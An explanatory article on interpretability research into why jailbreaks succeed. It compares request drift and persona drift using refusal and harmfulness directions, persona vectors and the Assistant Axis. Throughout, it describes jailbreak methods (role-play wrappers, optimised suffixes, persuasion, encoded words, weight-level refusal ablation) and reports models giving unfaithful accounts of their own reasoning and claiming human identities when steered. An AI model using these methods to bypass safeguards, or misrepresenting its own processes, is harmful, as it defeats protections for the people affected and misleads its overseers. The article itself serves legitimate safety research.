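# Does a jailbroken language model misjudge the request or play a different character?

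## What are the two explanations of a successful jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Often the prompt states the harmful request openly and surrounds it with text that gets the model to comply. For example, a user may argue that the purpose is legitimate, append a string of characters that an optimisation program has found to work, or give the model a part to play in a story. Such attacks are known to succeed, but there are two competing explanations of what they change inside the model. One is that the model comes to represent the request as less harmful than it is. The other is that the model comes to represent itself as a character other than its usual assistant, one for whom the harm is no reason to refuse.

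Both explanations concern representations, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that researchers can measure and alter. Neither requires the model to have beliefs or a self in the human sense.

The idea that a model has a "usual" character comes from how developers build it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. That collection contains many kinds of speaker, so the model learns to continue the words of many characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then teach it to play one character in particular, a helpful and harmless AI assistant, using curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against a written specification. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is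 therefore also a prediction of what the assistant character would write in reply.

### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, or vector, which passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

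The attention output brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) output is computed for each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is used repeatedly in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The vector's value at a particular token and layer is called an activation.

The choice of token matters. A chat template surrounds the user's request with special tokens, the last few of which mark the end of the user's turn and introduce the reply. Each token's activations can depend on everything before it, so the activations at these last tokens can carry information about the whole request just before the reply begins.

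Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of activations. The usual way to find such a direction is to take a difference of means. Researchers run the model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, average the activations of each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the average was (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the same direction with length one, (0.6, 0.8).

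The projection of an activation onto this direction measures how much of the activation lies along it. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. A new prompt with the activation (5, 2.5) has a projection of 5, which is much closer to the harmful average's projection, so a researcher would take this as a sign that the property is present.

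A projection is only a reading, however. A direction may correlate with a concept without having any effect on what the model writes, much as a thermometer can follow the heat of a room without warming it. Researchers therefore also intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a direction *r* to the activation *h*, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αr

In the example, adding (3, 4) to a harmless prompt at (2, 0.5) moves it to (5, 4.5). Its projection rises from 1.6 to 6.6, slightly beyond the harmful average. Projection removal, which some papers call ablation or knockout, does the reverse and deletes whatever lies along the direction. With r̂ for the direction at length one, the formula is:

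h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

For the prompt at (5, 2.5), removing the direction subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2, −1.5). The projection is now zero, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. If the model's behaviour changes after this edit but not after an equivalent edit along a random direction, that is good evidence that the original direction plays a causal part.

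### The single-direction account of refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study that applied these methods to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. It then kept the vector that performed best on a separate set of prompts.

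Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a standard benchmark. When the researchers removed the projection onto the chosen vector at every layer and token, refusal rates fell and the models wrote unsafe answers. When they added the vector at one layer, the models started refusing harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

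Arditi and colleagues also showed that the same removal can be built permanently into a model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can jailbreak it this way. On a second benchmark, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests. The edited Llama-2 7B did so for 22.6% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 79.9% without it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, although steering along any of them raised refusal in much the same way.

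The 2024 experiments also left some doubt about what the direction represents. The models mostly refused the harmful instructions in the contrast and answered the harmless ones, so a vector that separates the two sets could track harm, refusal or a mixture of both. If an attack lowers the projection onto this direction, the model may now represent the request as less harmful. It could equally represent the harm as before but no longer be about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They identified a harmfulness direction, read at the last token of the request, that differs from the refusal direction, read at the template tokens after it.

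### Request drift, persona drift and a failed link

Suppose a user asks a model how to get into a neighbour's locked house without leaving a trace, and the model refuses. The user then puts the same sentence into a longer prompt about a retired burglar teaching an apprentice, and the model answers in full.

Request drift is a change in how the model represents the request, especially how harmful it represents it to be. On this explanation, the assistant is still the one answering, but it misjudges what the user is asking. The story makes the burglary request look like a plot detail or a question from a homeowner who wants to test the locks. The model would have refused if it had represented the request as a plan for a burglary.

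There is some direct evidence that this happens. Zhao and colleagues examined persuasion attacks, which rephrase a request with arguments for answering it, and found that in some cases the model's harmfulness reading moved to the harmless side. A similar shift can occur without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracks the reading sentence by sentence through the written reasoning of s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on mathematical problems, as it works on a request for extremist propaganda. At first, the reasoning shows signs that the model recognises the harm. By the twentieth sentence, the harmfulness reading has dropped and compliance has risen, and the model then gives a harmful answer.

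Persona drift is a change in which character the model represents itself as, away from its default assistant. In this case, the model still represents the request as one for a burglary plan, but it answers as a burglar would, without objecting. The main support for this possibility comes from Lu and colleagues, who argue that post-training moves a model towards one region in a space of possible characters but tethers it there only loosely. They measure how far a model is from the default assistant along an Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many played roles to the default assistant. When they steered models away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to adopt other identities completely.

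An assistant can write a burglar's dialogue as a novelist would and still be the assistant, so writing in a character's voice is not enough to count as persona drift. Lu and colleagues drew a similar distinction between responses that fully took over the assigned role and those that showed traits of the role but still identified the speaker as an AI. Establishing whether a model has drifted requires measuring which character it represents itself as.

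It is also possible that neither representation has changed. In this case, failed recognition-to-refusal, the model represents the request as harmful and itself as the assistant but still does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in attacks that use optimised suffixes or fixed prompt templates. These attacks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness reading stayed high. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, report a related pattern for role-play. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and compared the activations for the two. In successful attacks, the difference remained strong at the request itself but weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Those measurements track the harm signal, however, and its weakening does not by itself rule out a change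 of character as the cause.

The three explanations can all be true at once, and one may cause another. Persona drift might produce request drift, for example, if the new character judges the same request more leniently. The evidence is firmer that a change of character can break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at a late layer restored refusal to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. They conclude that the model still computed a refusal but the persona prevented its expression. The persona was induced by an artificial edit rather than a prompt, and more than half of the steered answers were incoherent. The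 result therefore shows that a persona can block refusal in this way, but not how often this happens in real jailbreaks.

Both explanations can also apply to a single reply, one after the other. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes an attack on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that hid a dangerous word in a simple code. The model decoded the word and began to give instructions before it had registered what the request was about, which is a misread request in the terms used above. Once it had registered this, the failure became a failed link: the model still continued to the end of the sentence, because internal features that promote grammatical and consistent text outweighed the pressure to refuse. It refused only in the next sentence.

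### Why neither the answer nor the model's own account is decisive

Someone who sees only the instructions for entering the house cannot tell which of these happened. Criminal slang and a boastful tone would fit a burglar persona, but they would also fit an assistant that took the request for fiction, or one that recognised the harm and followed the style instructions anyway.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026) illustrate the problem experimentally in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They made two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe in three ways: by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by deleting a refusal direction from the weights. All the altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmful compliance. When asked to assess the same requests, the models altered by reinforcement learning rated them as policy violations about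 as strongly as the original models did, but the fine-tuned models had largely lost this ability.

An instruction to reflect on safety before answering also affected the two altered Qwen models differently. It lowered the compliance score from 5.0 to 1.0 in the model altered by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the fine-tuned model. Kabir and Tiganj treat this as a general difference between the two methods, but their Llama results do not support that, since those scores fell to 2.7 and 2.5 respectively. The study altered weights and used no jailbreak prompts, so it applies to prompt attacks only by analogy. It does show that equally compliant models can have very different internal states.

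Asking the model why it answered is less informative than it seems, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any access to the process it describes. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

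More systematic tests support this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activation pattern of a known concept into several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when it was inserted at a suitable layer and strength. The models therefore have some capacity for self-report, but it is unreliable. Lindsey also notes that a model may conclude that it has been jailbroken just by reading its own earlier replies, as any outside reader could. Self-reports are even harder to trust after a jailbreak because, if persona drift has occurred, the explanation comes from the same altered character that gave the answer.

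Models do better at forecasting whether they will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict their response to each of 300 requests, then presented each request again in a fresh conversation. Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Even a perfect forecast would not show why a jailbreak works, because a model could correctly predict that it will answer the burglar's apprentice whether the jailbreak changed its judgment of the request, the character it plays or the link to refusal.

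## How is the model's judgement of a request read from its activations?

A measure of how harmful the model judges a request to be can help explain jailbreaks only if it doesn't simply track whether the model refuses. If it did, it would fall whenever an attack succeeded, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a measure slightly earlier in the prompt than most previous work had. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token, after which the model begins its reply.

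When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that follow the request, the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. The requests had not changed, so some of the signal to refuse seemed to form only at the template tokens. The experiment did not show what the activations at the end of the request represent.

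### Building the two directions

For each model, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it accepted, and averaged the activations of each group at every layer. The two directions are differences between these averages:

harmfulness direction = harmful mean − harmless mean, at the last request token

refusal direction = refused mean − accepted mean, at the last template token

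The model refuses most of the harmful requests in the first formula, like those in the second, so these contrasts have the same ambiguity as the one Arditi and colleagues used.

To resolve it, Zhao and colleagues turned to requests on which harm and refusal come apart. Some were harmful requests that the model answered. Others were harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. They compared each request with the two averages using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, the calculation is the same as for a projection, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0. With *h* for the activation of a new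 request, the score at one layer is:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests)

A positive score means the request is nearer to the harmful group. At the last request token, harmful requests that the models had answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that they had refused mostly scored negative, so the activations there sorted requests by harm. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the activations sorted requests by refusal, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens in between and found that only the last request token sorted both groups by harm in all three models. They use the average of *s* over all layers at that token as the harmfulness reading for jailbreaks.

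### Testing what the directions do

Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests made Llama-3-8B refuse them. The refusal rate peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction, at layer 9, and at 100% with the refusal direction, at layer 11. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused much less refusal than the refusal direction did. These results do not show that the directions represent different things, because we would expect a model to refuse whether an edit makes it represent the request as harmful or pushes it directly towards refusing.

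Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two possibilities would lead to different answers. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer here is "No", because the request is harmless, and a push towards refusal should also favour a word like "No". If the model starts to represent the request as harmful, it should switch to "Certainly".

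Steering along the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly" on harmless requests, whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and in Llama-3, though they had to adapt the wording to each model because small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

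Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template. When they restricted the refusal direction to the request, it had almost no effect. So although the directions clearly act differently, the contrast between "Certainly" and "No" comes partly from applying them to different tokens. The experiment covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

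### Adding the first words of the reply

A reading from the prompt cannot show whether the model registers harm once it starts writing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the reply in *HARC*, which also proposes a way to train the two signals to occur together. They computed the prompt directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of the models' replies.

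This required three sets of replies: benign answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers. Since the models would not normally write the harmful answers, the researchers obtained them by removing the refusal direction during generation. Writing "normalise" for scaling a vector to length one, the two new directions are:

reply harmfulness = normalise(mean of harmful answers − mean of benign answers)

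reply refusal = normalise(mean of refusals − mean of harmful answers)

These contrasts separate harm from refusal better than the prompt contrasts do. The first compares two sets of answers that both comply, and the second compares replies to harmful prompts only. One weakness is that the replies also differ in wording. A refusal often opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that request", which can make up much of an average over only 32 tokens.

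In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two reply directions is 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is 0.42 and 0.69 at the same layers. By the formulas, a positive cosine means that the average refusal has a higher projection onto the reply harmfulness direction than the average harmful answer. A high reading during the reply therefore doesn't prove that the model is writing something harmful, since a refusal would also produce one. The reading may mean that the model represents the subject under discussion as harmful whether it refuses or answers.

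### Are harmfulness and refusal separate?

Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.1 is low but higher than expected by chance.

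The cosine similarity between the two prompt directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that it peaks around layer 12, then falls through the later layers to nearly zero around layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply at the last layer.

They also extended the comparison to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompt directions were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma and most entangled in Mistral and Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the low values for Qwen in their other analysis. They compared the models at layers chosen with a score that rewards separation between harmfulness and refusal, so some of the separation at those layers is due to the selection.

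Two other papers report low cosines. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) derived a harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, by contrasting harmful requests with harmless twins. That direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, yet it separated the twins well, with the two averages about five standard deviations apart. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The cosine was at most 0.10 at every layer, and the length of the change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. That would fit a model that detects harm early and writes the refusal into its activations late.

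The contrary evidence comes from *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a study of eight open models by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026). They presented the same harmful tasks either in ordinary conversation or with software tools the model could use to carry them out. Their harm direction contrasts harmful tasks with benign ones, and their refusal direction contrasts harmful tasks that a model refused with harmful tasks that it did not. The cosines between the two directions were 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value that the noise in the estimates allows. Rodríguez and colleagues call this correspondence approximate and accept that some separation remains.

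| Study | Model | Harm direction from | Refusal direction from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | last request token | last template token | about 0.1 on average |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | last request token | last template token | peak near layer 12, close to 0 near layer 27 |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | last request token | last template token | 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers |
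| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | GPT-OSS | last request token | token before the reply | 0.16 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | eight models | token before the reply | token before the reply | 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling |

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is token position. Rodríguez and colleagues took both directions from the last token before the reply, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations differ mainly by whether the model refuses the prompt. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts at that token would then produce a direction that largely overlaps with the refusal direction. The results for GPT-OSS fit this explanation, since Rodríguez and colleagues tested a 20-billion-parameter version of it.

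Based on depth alone, we would expect the opposite result. Rodríguez and colleagues used the deepest layer they examined in each model, and in Llama-3.1-8B the late layers are where Chua and colleagues found the clearest separation, yet this model reached 0.78 of the ceiling. The sharp rise at the end of Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the last layer may be a special case, so depth could still contribute.

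The choice of prompts is harder to assess. Comparing refused and answered tasks that are all harmful should remove harm from the refusal direction, yet that direction stayed close to the harm direction. The models may have refused the more blatantly harmful tasks, so the contrast still captured degrees of harm. Testing this would require computing both directions at both tokens, across all layers, on a single set of prompts.

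A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weak evidence that they are different concepts, because two directions for harm can also have a low cosine. Rodríguez and colleagues computed separate harm directions for the conversational and tool versions of the same tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, these had a cosine of only 0.22, while two estimates from different halves of one version's data had a cosine of 0.99. Yet each direction worked on the other version. For a random pair of one harmful and one benign task, the conversational direction ranked the harmful one higher 81% of the time in the tool version, and the tool direction did so 92% of the time in conversation. The task with the added question is better evidence on whether harmfulness and refusal differ, because it compares the directions' effects.

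Harm and refusal don't always go together, even when the cosine is high. In the same study, giving Llama-3.1-8B tools and telling it to use them lowered its refusal rate from 94.1% to 9.6%. A fall in the harm reading does not fully explain this drop. Among the third of tasks with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates at matched readings were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation, depending on the model. With tools, the models appeared to refuse only at a higher level of represented harm.

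All of these comparisons also assume that refusal has a usable direction of its own. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that writes the opening words of the model's reply. With harm held fixed, it found no single direction that cleanly separated refusal from compliance or could steer the model between them.

### What a harmfulness reading can confuse with harm

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between two sets of prompts. The sets may be chosen to differ in harmfulness, but they usually come from different collections and also differ in other ways.

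The topic of a request can affect the reading. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then subtracted harmfulness directions from requests in this category and asked the model whether the prompt was harmful. Subtracting the category's own direction could make the model answer "No" for every request. The direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of requests, and the average direction over all categories for 52%. A low reading on a general harmfulness direction could therefore mean that the direction poorly represents the kind of harm in the request.

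The same problem appeared when the researchers used the reading as a classifier. The Qwen2 version identified 21.5% of unsafe examples in the sexual content from a moderation dataset. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% after they included a few examples from that category in the harmful average.

Refusal directions may also vary by subject. Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the refusal directions for their 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, well below the 0.89 in Qwen2. But their categories extended beyond harm to incomplete questions and tasks outside the model's abilities, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another. They took every direction from just before the reply, and note that earlier tokens would help separate features of the request from features of the coming answer.

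A prompt's wording can be just as misleading. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers trained on activations to detect malicious prompts. With Gemma-3-4B, their accuracy was about 99% on the original prompts but only 8% to 25% on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. That is well below the roughly 50% expected by chance, so the classifiers were relying on misleading cues, including the phrasing of instructions and words that often occur in malicious requests.

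Zhao and colleagues can partly answer this objection. The harmless requests that their models refused came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that deliberately use alarming words, and the reading at the last request token still placed them on the harmless side. But XSTest also supplied some of the requests in the harmless average, and the answered harmful requests came partly from the same collections as the refused ones. A reading based on the style of each collection could therefore have sorted some of the requests the same way.

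The final token of a request can dominate the result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built harm directions at that token in 75 training runs and reported that the token's identity explained the projections in 71 of them. If most harmful examples ended in a word and most harmless ones in a full stop, for instance, the direction could partly be detecting full stops. Some information remained after the paper corrected for this by centring the projections separately for each final token. Prompts that scored higher in one model still tended to score higher in others trained on the same kind of data, with an average corrected correlation of 0.74.

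The direction could also reflect length if the harmful examples were brief commands and the harmless ones longer messages. If the harmful examples were chosen from prompts that the model had refused, the direction may favour the forms of harm that safety training covers best. Zhao and colleagues found that their classifier improved when they added harmful requests that the models had accepted, along with refused ones from another collection.

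Changing a prompt's format can also change the harm reading, even when the task stays the same. In the dense models that Rodríguez and colleagues studied, between 81% and 100% of tasks had a lower harm reading in the tool version. Relative to the normal spread of activations, however, the shift along the harm direction was about as large as the shift along a random one. The new format had moved the activations in general, with no special effect on harm, so the lower readings don't show request drift.

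A role-play wrapper may change the topic, wording and length of a prompt together. It may also add text after the harmful request, so that the last token of the user's message belongs to the wrapper. A lower reading is much stronger evidence of request drift if the reading for a harmless request in the same wrapper does not fall by the same amount, which is why the paired design of Chowdhury and colleagues is useful.

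## How is the character the model is playing read from its activations?

To find a direction for character, researchers have the model answer the same questions as two different characters, so that the two sets of answers differ mainly in the character giving them. They find a harmfulness direction by contrasting two kinds of request instead.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or calm. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for 240 traits using a procedure they credit to *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). For each trait, another language model writes five pairs of system prompts. For "impolite", one prompt in a pair tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay respectful. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts.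 The questions never ask for the trait directly, but the answers can show it.

A judge, which is also a language model, scores each answer from 0 (the trait is absent) to 100 (it is strongly present). This step matters because a model may ignore an instruction or refuse to follow it. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart. They then averaged the residual stream over every token of the replies:

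persona vector = mean of replies that show the trait − mean of replies that suppress it

Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so differences in topic largely cancel out, but differences in wording remain. For example, the average for rude replies includes their rude words.

A persona reading also comes later than Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness reading, because it usually averages activations over the reply. It can therefore show which character the model plays in a harmful answer without showing that the model was already playing that character before it began to comply.

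### How well persona vectors track traits

If a persona vector represents a trait, adding it should make the trait stronger. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the more strongly the researchers steered along each vector, the higher a judge scored the replies for the corresponding trait. Vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosines. Persona vectors can also measure how much of a trait is present, as well as whether it is there. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five different levels, and the vector readings rose roughly linearly with the level.

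The traits are not independent, however. *PERSONA* found a positive cosine between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", probably because texts that describe anxious people often describe them as distracted too. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measured the overlap among eight persona vectors using their effective rank, which would be 8 if all the directions mattered equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. The effective rank was between 1.85 and 3.74, depending on the model. Eight trait readings may therefore contain only as much separate information as two to four independent ones, and a rise in one trait can partly reflect another.

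The definition of a trait also limits what its vector can detect. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" out of malice. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil text into four types proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a challenge to one's ego, harm justified by moral ideals, and harm for pleasure. Attacks after a challenge to one's ego and harm justified by ideals were rare. A vector for evil may therefore respond weakly to a zealot, or to a retired burglar who enjoys teaching his trade and wishes no one harm.

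Su, Zhou and colleagues used such a vector to study jailbreaks in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on malicious answers to health questions, then gave it harmful instructions, either directly or in prompts written to suit the evil character. They projected the average activation of each reply onto the evil vector. The projection was high when a jailbreak succeeded and near its baseline when the model refused a direct instruction. In another version, which became evil only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the projection rose only with the trigger.

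These results fit persona drift, but the replies being compared may differ in character and also differ in content. Those with high projections are harmful answers and those with low projections are refusals, so the projection may partly reflect harmful content in any voice. Testing harmful answers given in the assistant's usual voice would help to separate the effect of character from that of content. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It also concerns a character that fine-tuning had already put into the model. Before fine-tuning, the same kind of prompt produced harmful answers in 0% of cases with Qwen and 1% with Llama-3.1-8B.

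### From 275 roles to the Assistant Axis

A jailbreak can assign any character, so a researcher may not know in advance which trait to look for. The Assistant Axis instead measures how far the model is from its default character, whatever character it is playing.

Lu and colleagues constructed it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including *consultant*, *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would probably answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role. For the default assistant, they collected 1,200 replies to the same questions, using either no system prompt or one of four that told the model to respond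 as itself.

A judge sorted the replies for each role by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the last group. For each remaining group with at least ten replies, they computed a vector by averaging the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the replies. A role could therefore yield two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463.

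They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Only 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. On ordinary chat replies, the persona components explained much less of the variation in activations, between 19.4% and 33.6%. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply.

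The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. Roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *trickster* were at one end, and roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* were at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles. On the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either edge.

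Lu and colleagues therefore suspected that the models' main distinction between characters is how much they resemble the assistant. To measure this resemblance directly, they defined the axis as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean of default replies − mean of fully played role vectors

At the middle layer, this direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means because the first component may represent something else in other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant was not at either end of the first component.

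The axis still depends on which roles go into the average, so a distance along it is a distance towards one particular average of other characters. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a persona vector for the assistant using five roles from the far end of the axis as its opposite. The vector's cosine with the original axis was 0.831.

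Lu and colleagues also ran the replies written by Gemma's chat model through its base version, which was pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The first components of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.93, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the distinctions between characters come largely from pretraining. The result also means that a model can produce very similar readings for text it did not write, so the axis may partly represent the character in the text, whoever wrote it.

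### Steering away from the assistant

To test whether the axis has any effect on the model's identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, such as *researcher*, *debugger* and *lawyer*. Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still identifying themselves as an AI. The researchers gave each role four system prompts, asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and steered the models away from the assistant at every token. A judge then classified the identity in each reply as the AI assistant or as one of three alternatives:

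- A human identity had a human name or lived experience. As a debugger, Qwen called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. As an economist, it said that it had been born in São Paulo.
- A nonhuman identity had an invented name more suitable for software, such as "Echo" or "AccountBot".
- A mystical identity spoke in esoteric and theatrical prose. As a moderator, Llama described itself as a guardian of the cosmos.

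Steering made the alternative identities more common in all three models. Qwen was the most likely to adopt a human identity, Gemma adopted nonhuman identities more often, and Llama adopted both equally often. When steered to the extreme, Llama and Gemma became mystical, and Qwen sometimes did too. In its summary of the work, Anthropic suggests that the far end of "average role-playing" may have a shared style.

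This is good evidence that the axis affects which identity a model claims. It also shows that the axis does not determine the new character by itself, since the same edit produced an economist or a debugger depending on the system prompt. The mystical style makes large movements harder to interpret. None of the prompts asked for it, so a very low projection could reflect this style more than the character a user assigned.

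The steering test measured its effect by what the models wrote. Using the axis itself to measure the effect of an edit is riskier, because whatever the edit adds to the residual stream tends to carry forward. If the added direction has a high cosine with the axis, the reading will change even if later layers do nothing with it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this in a study of a similar axis. It edits the model along random features, fits a line that predicts the shift in the reading from each feature's cosine with the axis, and counts only the shift beyond that prediction as active.

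### How much the reading depends on the latest message

A measure of character should change when the character changes, but the Assistant Axis also seems to respond to the kind of task the user sets.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations into embeddings, vectors that summarise each message's meaning, and used regression to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

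A reading with no memory of earlier turns could produce the low figure for movement, so that figure does not establish that earlier turns matter. Suppose that the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. The change between two replies depends on both the latest message and the one before it, so the latest message alone would explain about 33% of the variance in that change if successive messages were unrelated. If the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.5, as they might in a conversation on one subject, the figure would be 12%.

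The regression cannot rule out an influence of earlier turns either, because a language model played the user and wrote each message in response to the conversation so far. If the model under study began to speak mystically, the simulated user might have asked more mystical questions, and those messages would carry information about the character the model under study was already playing.

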